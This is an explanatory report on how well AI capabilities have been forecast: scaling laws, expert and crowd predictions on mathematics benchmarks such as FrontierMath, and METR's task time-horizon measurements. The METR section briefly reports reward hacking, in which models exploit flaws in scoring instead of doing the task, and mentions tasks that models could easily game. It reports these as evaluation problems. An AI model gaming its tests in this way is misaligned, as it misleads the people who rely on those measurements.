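OpenAI made the best-known attempt at such a forecast while it was training GPT-4. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it predicted the pass rate on HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, using a law similar to the one for loss:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate removes much of the distortion from strict marking. OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published example, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

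This was a real forecast, which is rare in this field, but the task suited the method. The law requires pass rates above zero, so OpenAI fitted it only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The method therefore can't predict an ability that small models lack entirely.

Extrapolating from smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. In the task Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend among earlier models, which had done worse on the task as they grew, so extending that trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

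Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. They took saved copies from different points in the training of three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and finetuned them on the task in question. Finetuned models rose above chance earlier in training than models that only had examples in their prompt, and more finetuning data moved the starting point earlier still. The relationship followed a simple curve:

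E = k(log D)^α + m

Here E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and m are fitted constants. Setting D to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning. On four benchmarks, the forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, a factor of four would give roughly ten months' notice.

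These successes may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The standard was fairly strict, since a task counted as predictable only if its scores lay on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-curve therefore counted as irregular.

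Small changes in method also affected the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues used models from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may solve some of these problems.

### Better methods in 2026

Careless tuning may be one cause of the trouble. Before training, developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the scaling law for loss holds even in models with 4 million parameters, but shows up only after an extensive search for good settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, the law was not visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need such an extensive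 search because few settings suit them. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extend the curve a long way.

Other researchers have looked for signs of an ability before a model can use it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, fed models expert solutions and measured how well each model predicted each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it. They used these measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks. On average, their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by ordinary loss.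 They also forecast how accuracy would change later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

The longest reach belongs to van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made benchmarks easier by giving models part of the solution. In one version the model sees the beginning of a worked answer, and in another it sees the whole answer with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. Small models that score near zero on the original test then score well above it, and more help raises accuracy much as more compute does. In its simplest form, the law they fitted is the S-curve used to combine benchmarks, with help as a second ingredient:

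accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃)

H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. The researchers fit the law to small models given many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to a large model's compute.

They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

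Van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than the fourfold increase that Snell and colleagues managed. But the models whose scores they predicted already existed, and the largest used about a thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. The models in each family also share a training recipe, so the law can't be used to anticipate a new method, such as the one behind reasoning models.

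*Hinted Scaling Laws* and the work of Patel and colleagues both depend on having solutions to learn from. These are easy to find for school mathematics. To forecast a dangerous ability, such as planning an attack on a power grid, somebody would first have to write out how to do it. Neither approach would work for problems that are still unsolved, because nobody can write out the solutions.

The same need arises with agents. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, presents a way to predict which pre-trained models will become good coding agents after post-training. Many pre-trained models can't issue a valid command to a tool, so testing them directly reveals little. The researchers instead used records of successful work by finished agents to test what the pre-trained models could already do. Across ten pairs of models, the resulting rankings agreed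 closely with the finished agents' results on SWE-bench Verified. A ranking helps a company choose which model to develop, but it doesn't show a regulator how capable the top-ranked model will be.

### Gains after training

Better elicitation can raise a model's scores long after a forecast or a safety test. For example, the largest GPT-3 model got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no solved sums in the prompt, 65.5% with one, and 80.4% with 50.

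The same 50 examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 1.4% to 8.4%. This gain was much smaller than the larger model's in percentage points but nearly equal in log-odds, at 1.9 compared with 2.1. (At 6.7 billion parameters the gain was 1.3 in log-odds, though that figure is based on very few correct answers.) A technique that seems barely worth using on a weak model may therefore greatly improve a strong model's results.

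Some techniques have no effect on a model, or make it worse, until the model is large enough. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Training models to follow written instructions lowered scores for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them for much larger ones. A company that had tried this training only on small models might have abandoned it, although another group soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

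The right technique can also give a very small model an ability. In finetuned models, writing out the working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, given only examples in its prompt, needed 175 billion parameters and about 3,500 times as much compute to begin solving four- and five-digit sums.

Post-training now produces many of these gains, often by bringing out abilities the model already had, according to recent studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). A compute threshold, a legal limit based on training compute, can miss these gains.

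Testers can partly predict sudden gains by finetuning a model on the task that worries them. Results from Snell and colleagues suggest that if finetuning on a few hundred examples is enough to make a failing model succeed, a somewhat stronger model may soon succeed without it.

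## Mathematics: forecasts and results, 2021 to 2026

Forecasting from small models requires access to them, so most people who predict AI progress rely on published scores and their own judgment. Mathematics is a good field for checking that judgment because people have made dated, numerical forecasts of AI's mathematical ability since 2021, and most test problems have answers that are plainly right or wrong. Most of the forecasts were too low, some by a very wide margin. One large group came close, though partly by luck.

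### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, which Steinhardt's group had compiled from mathematics contest problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

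The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but models scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In log-odds, models gained 2.6, compared with the 0.7 forecast. The forecasters had predicted a score just over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high at the time, and models reached it three years early.

Google released the winning result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had released the result a day later. When scores jump like this, whether a forecast for a single date looks accurate can depend on luck. The forecast for 2025 was far too low either way.

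Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which made some of them look more certain than they were. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the result would very probably have fallen above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The 2022 score was about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt believed he and most AI researchers would have done worse than the contestants. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

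Results on the other three benchmarks were more mixed. Models reached about 68% on MMLU, against a forecast of 57.1%. They did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in video and somewhat worse at classifying images that had been altered to fool them.

The next year's forecasts were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt registered in July 2022 with the results. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast. The crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were about as accurate as his, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had listed most of the sources of improvement in advance, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

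The rules also affected the result. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. That score didn't count because the contest, like the exams the problems came from, barred calculators.

### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual six-problem contest for school students. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard, under time limits, at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

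They bet credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits. The winner's credit is the logarithm, in base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities that the two had given to what happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

The amounts differ so much because both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure would be only weak evidence for one man's view over the other's. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He didn't think it would reveal much about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

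In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, according to the news agency AFP.

Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but even he thought the side he bet on was less likely than not. Some people were much more optimistic. Soon after Christiano published the terms, a play-money market on the question stood at 58%, until a trader who thought that too high pushed it down to 40%. A former Olympiad silver medallist argued in the comments that gold might be easier than it sounded, because computers could already handle most geometry problems and in some years a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problems.

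Professional forecasters were more sceptical than either man in the bet, or about as sceptical as Christiano. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events) and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they assigned to what later happened in AI:

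| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Yet across all 38 tournament questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so expecting little change was usually right, but that habit may have made superforecasters less accurate on AI.

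### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024 as a much harder test than MATH. It has hundreds of original, unpublished problems. In the main set, Tiers 1–3, about a quarter of the problems are at the level of a strong undergraduate or an Olympiad contestant, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist. A separate Tier 4 is harder still. According to Our World in Data, models can run Python code while they work and receive credit only for a correct final answer.

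The best model at FrontierMath's launch scored about 2%. Within a month OpenAI reported around 25% for its reasoning model o3, although Epoch AI later measured a best score of 18.7% for o3. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to a competition at MIT, described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. Eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team, but it solved fewer questions than the teams did between them.

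The most careful expert forecasts of FrontierMath come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

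The surveys run roughly monthly. Each has five or six questions, with rules set in advance for deciding the answers. LEAP shows the panellists past data and asks them to explain their reasoning. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, which give them a reason to report what they really believe. For many quantities they give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles, so researchers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the early surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

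People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results barely changed.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared his forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table gives the median forecasts for the best score on Tiers 1–3, with a dash where there is no figure:

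| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 31% | – | 55% | 75% |
| LEAP public | 27% | – | 38% | 50% |
| Todd | – | 32% | – | 97% |
| Result | 40.7% | 94% by September | – | – |

The actual score at the end of 2025 was just below the typical expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. The experts' forecasts proved much too low in 2026, when models reached 94% by September. That was slightly above the typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030, which was 93%. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists about the long run, but models passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

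Part of the rise in 2026 came from the June corrections to the test. Epoch AI's early checks had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, but the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1–3 and 5 removed ones, together 44% of the 290 in the scored set. If a perfect model had been marked wrong on all of these, it would have scored only 56% on the old version. The highest possible score must have been a little higher, because models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by the time Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

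The forecasts therefore concerned a flawed test on which a score of 94% may have been impossible. They were too low, but by how much is uncertain. Models had beaten Todd's forecast for 2026 on the old version of the test by the end of 2025. Before the correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached about 50%, close to what the experts expected for the end of 2027.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those that Epoch AI withheld. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the withheld ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison shows no clear sign of cheating,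 but the samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, their median forecast was that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, but none had solved more than one.

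### Open problems

A benchmark problem has a known answer, and models sometimes find a shortcut to it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Searching the literature helps much less with a famous open problem, because no complete solution has been published.

LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each, and only one had been solved when LEAP asked. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been more pessimistic, with a median date of about 2054 for solving a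 problem of this kind.

By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The problem was whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved with AI. Two of the six Millennium problems that were open when LEAP asked its question had been solved within three months.

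LEAP will count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports it, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. LEAP's question about the end of 2027 could therefore resolve as "no" even if AI had solved a problem more than a year earlier.

Qualitative forecasts are also hard to score. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). After AI produced dozens of proofs that summer, the forecaster first decided the prediction had failed, then found the case less clear.

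Todd had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas. Few people foresaw how small the gap would be. One was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". A single correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, since a few of many confident predictions will come true by chance.

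### A survey that came close

The 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025, in a survey by the website AI Digest, were much closer on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts, although most had more time left to predict. Epoch AI's analysis gives these medians and results:

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
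| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group was unusual. The AI Digest found most of its forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% had worked or studied in AI, but four-fifths of those had done so for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

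Expecting fast progress probably helped the forecasters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Within the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. The forecasters were also predicting only a short time ahead, and had a clear record of recent scores to extrapolate. Those who answered after OpenAI announced o3 had seen the FrontierMath score jump from 2% to 24%. LEAP showed its panel a lower figure, 19%, based on Epoch AI's own tests.

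They were also lucky that two errors partly cancelled. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined forecast of 40% was closer to the result than either group's median.

Other forecasters came close. At one point, Metaculus showed a forecast of 43.4% for the same date alongside its question on the MATH benchmark. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* correctly made 2026 the most likely year, at 41%, while 2025 was still possible.

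The survey's forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that programming suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to improve this score, and that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they begin to rise. Epoch AI finds all of these arguments broadly right and is unsure why the score stopped near 81%. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

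The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. They were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of those ranges did, compared with 77% for FrontierMath.

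Superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

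### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his early errors mainly on forecasting a partial return to an older, slower trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He says his forecasts improved once he stopped doing this at the end of 2025. His explanation fits the misses on FrontierMath well, but not Steinhardt's contest, which ended its first year long before the speed-up.

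Todd also admits he misread score curves by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. Some LEAP panellists seem to have made a related mistake. The best score at the time was only 19%, so the steep part of the S-curve was still to come, but panellists with low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off.

Even a forecaster who read the curve correctly could have been badly wrong. In April 2025, a straight line in log-odds from 2% at the launch of FrontierMath to 19% five months later would have predicted a score above 90% by the end of the year. The actual score was 40.7%, because o3 had made the early pace look faster than it was. Epoch AI's analysis made the same mistake in May 2025, predicting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. A new line from the launch to the end of 2025 would have predicted almost 90% for September 2026,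 close to the 94% that models reached on the corrected test.

Sudden jumps like o3's come from new training methods, which also best explain why the 2022 forecasts for MATH were too low. When Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, the published results on MATH came from models that mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. Google then trained Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text. Nobody could have calculated the date of Minerva's result from earlier scores, but with few models tested and so little known about what might work, the forecasters should have included a real chance of a very high score. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

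Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check, and several of LEAP's more optimistic panellists gave this as a reason for fast progress. A pessimistic panellist argued that models would improve slowly until they had more good solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning weakened that objection, because a model can learn from its own successful attempts. The ease of checking better explains why the new methods worked so well in mathematics than why progress came when it did, since checkable answers had been available all along.

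None of this explains the error in forecasting revenue, which depended on customers. Todd's scoring covers a wider set of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, while AI experts came closer. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to include, so the comparison is useful but not systematic.

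### How far the pattern extends

The tournament that produced the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts for Olympiad gold also produced forecasts for green technology that were much too optimistic, so forecasters have not underestimated technology in general. Its experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 0.6 million tonnes a year, 60 times the amount captured.

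These technologies need factories, materials and buyers. An AI system working on a proof needs none of them, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Most work falls somewhere in between. A model can test a program in seconds, but testing a drug or a teaching method may take months and requires other people to agree to the trial.

Mathematical ability is an imperfect guide even to closely related skills. Anyone who judged Anthropic's Claude models by mathematics alone would have underestimated their programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the models do better at programming than their overall scores suggest and have tended to do worse at mathematics, although the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

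Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%, so the error was much smaller than in the FrontierMath forecasts. Todd and most others also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and so far they have been right.

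## How long a task AI can finish: METR's measurements

A score of 94% on a mathematics benchmark gives an employer or a minister little idea of how much work AI can take over. METR measures models against human working time instead. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, and its chart of growing time horizons has become one of the most widely shared in AI.

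The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can handle rather than how long it can run unattended.

### Timing people, then models

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took some from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and wrote the other 66, which are short because early models could do almost nothing that takes a person longer than a few seconds. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

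*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

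METR then connects the model to scaffolding, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each remaining task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

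chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the S-curve that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, with task length as the measure of difficulty. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β.

Two points are enough to recover the whole curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0 between them, so β is about 0.41. The curve then gives these chances of success:

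| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow, so raising the model's success rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks about a tenth as long. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to use. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

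A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still be reliable on some of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model consistently completes can rely on it far more on those tasks than its average suggests.

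### From two seconds to 27 hours

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. METR has changed its tasks and calculations over time, so the last column gives the version used for each figure.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Original |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | Original |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | Original |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | January 2026 |
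| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | January 2026 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Corrected March 2026 |
| 2026 | Best public models in November | up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

The final row comes from METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The horizon grew almost 50,000-fold from GPT-2 to the best public models of late 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and early 2025, while Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it has recently doubled every 3.6 months.

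### New tasks and wide intervals

METR had to keep adding tasks because models were failing fewer of the existing ones. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53. The removals and changes were generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily game the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

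The new suite changed the measured pace of progress, though the models themselves had not changed:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree so closely partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The recent trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the revised suite better overall, but the change shows that the measured doubling time depends on which tasks are included.

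METR also switched to different software for running the tests, and o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. The difference in its scores was statistically significant, so o3 seems to have worked better with the old scaffolding.

The difficulty of measuring the strongest models is clearest with Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 February 2026, METR published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for it. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too steep, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Settings like this matter most for the strongest models. If a model solves most of the suite, its curve falls to 50% success near or beyond the longest tasks tested, and a slightly flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length.

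The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66, a twelvefold range. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks that it usually fails as well as enough that it usually passes. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is more certain than either model's horizon, because both took much the same test and many of the errors would affect them equally. Judging the gap by the Opus 4.6 interval alone would therefore be too pessimistic, since that interval doesn't rule out that Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5.

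In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. The following month, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The longer tasks in the November report raised that limit, which allowed METR to report a figure of 27 hours.

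### Extending the trend

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

27 × 2^(m/d) hours

The result for November 2027 depends heavily on d:

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's recent trend) | 10.1-fold | about 270 hours |
| 4.9 months (see below) | 5.5-fold | about 150 hours |
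| 7 months (trend from 2019 to early 2025) | 3.3-fold | about 89 hours |

The first figure is nearly seven 40-hour weeks of work, and the last is just over two. The middle row compares the best public models in two successive Novembers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, and 27 hours is 5.5 times that. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks, so it is weaker evidence than METR's own trend, but it does show that a slower trend than the fastest one is also reasonable.

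An early-2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found roughly tenfold yearly growth in the January data, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November trend still works out to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown.

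An error in the starting time horizon changes a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date of any milestone by about four months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 would delay the 270-hour milestone by 11 months.

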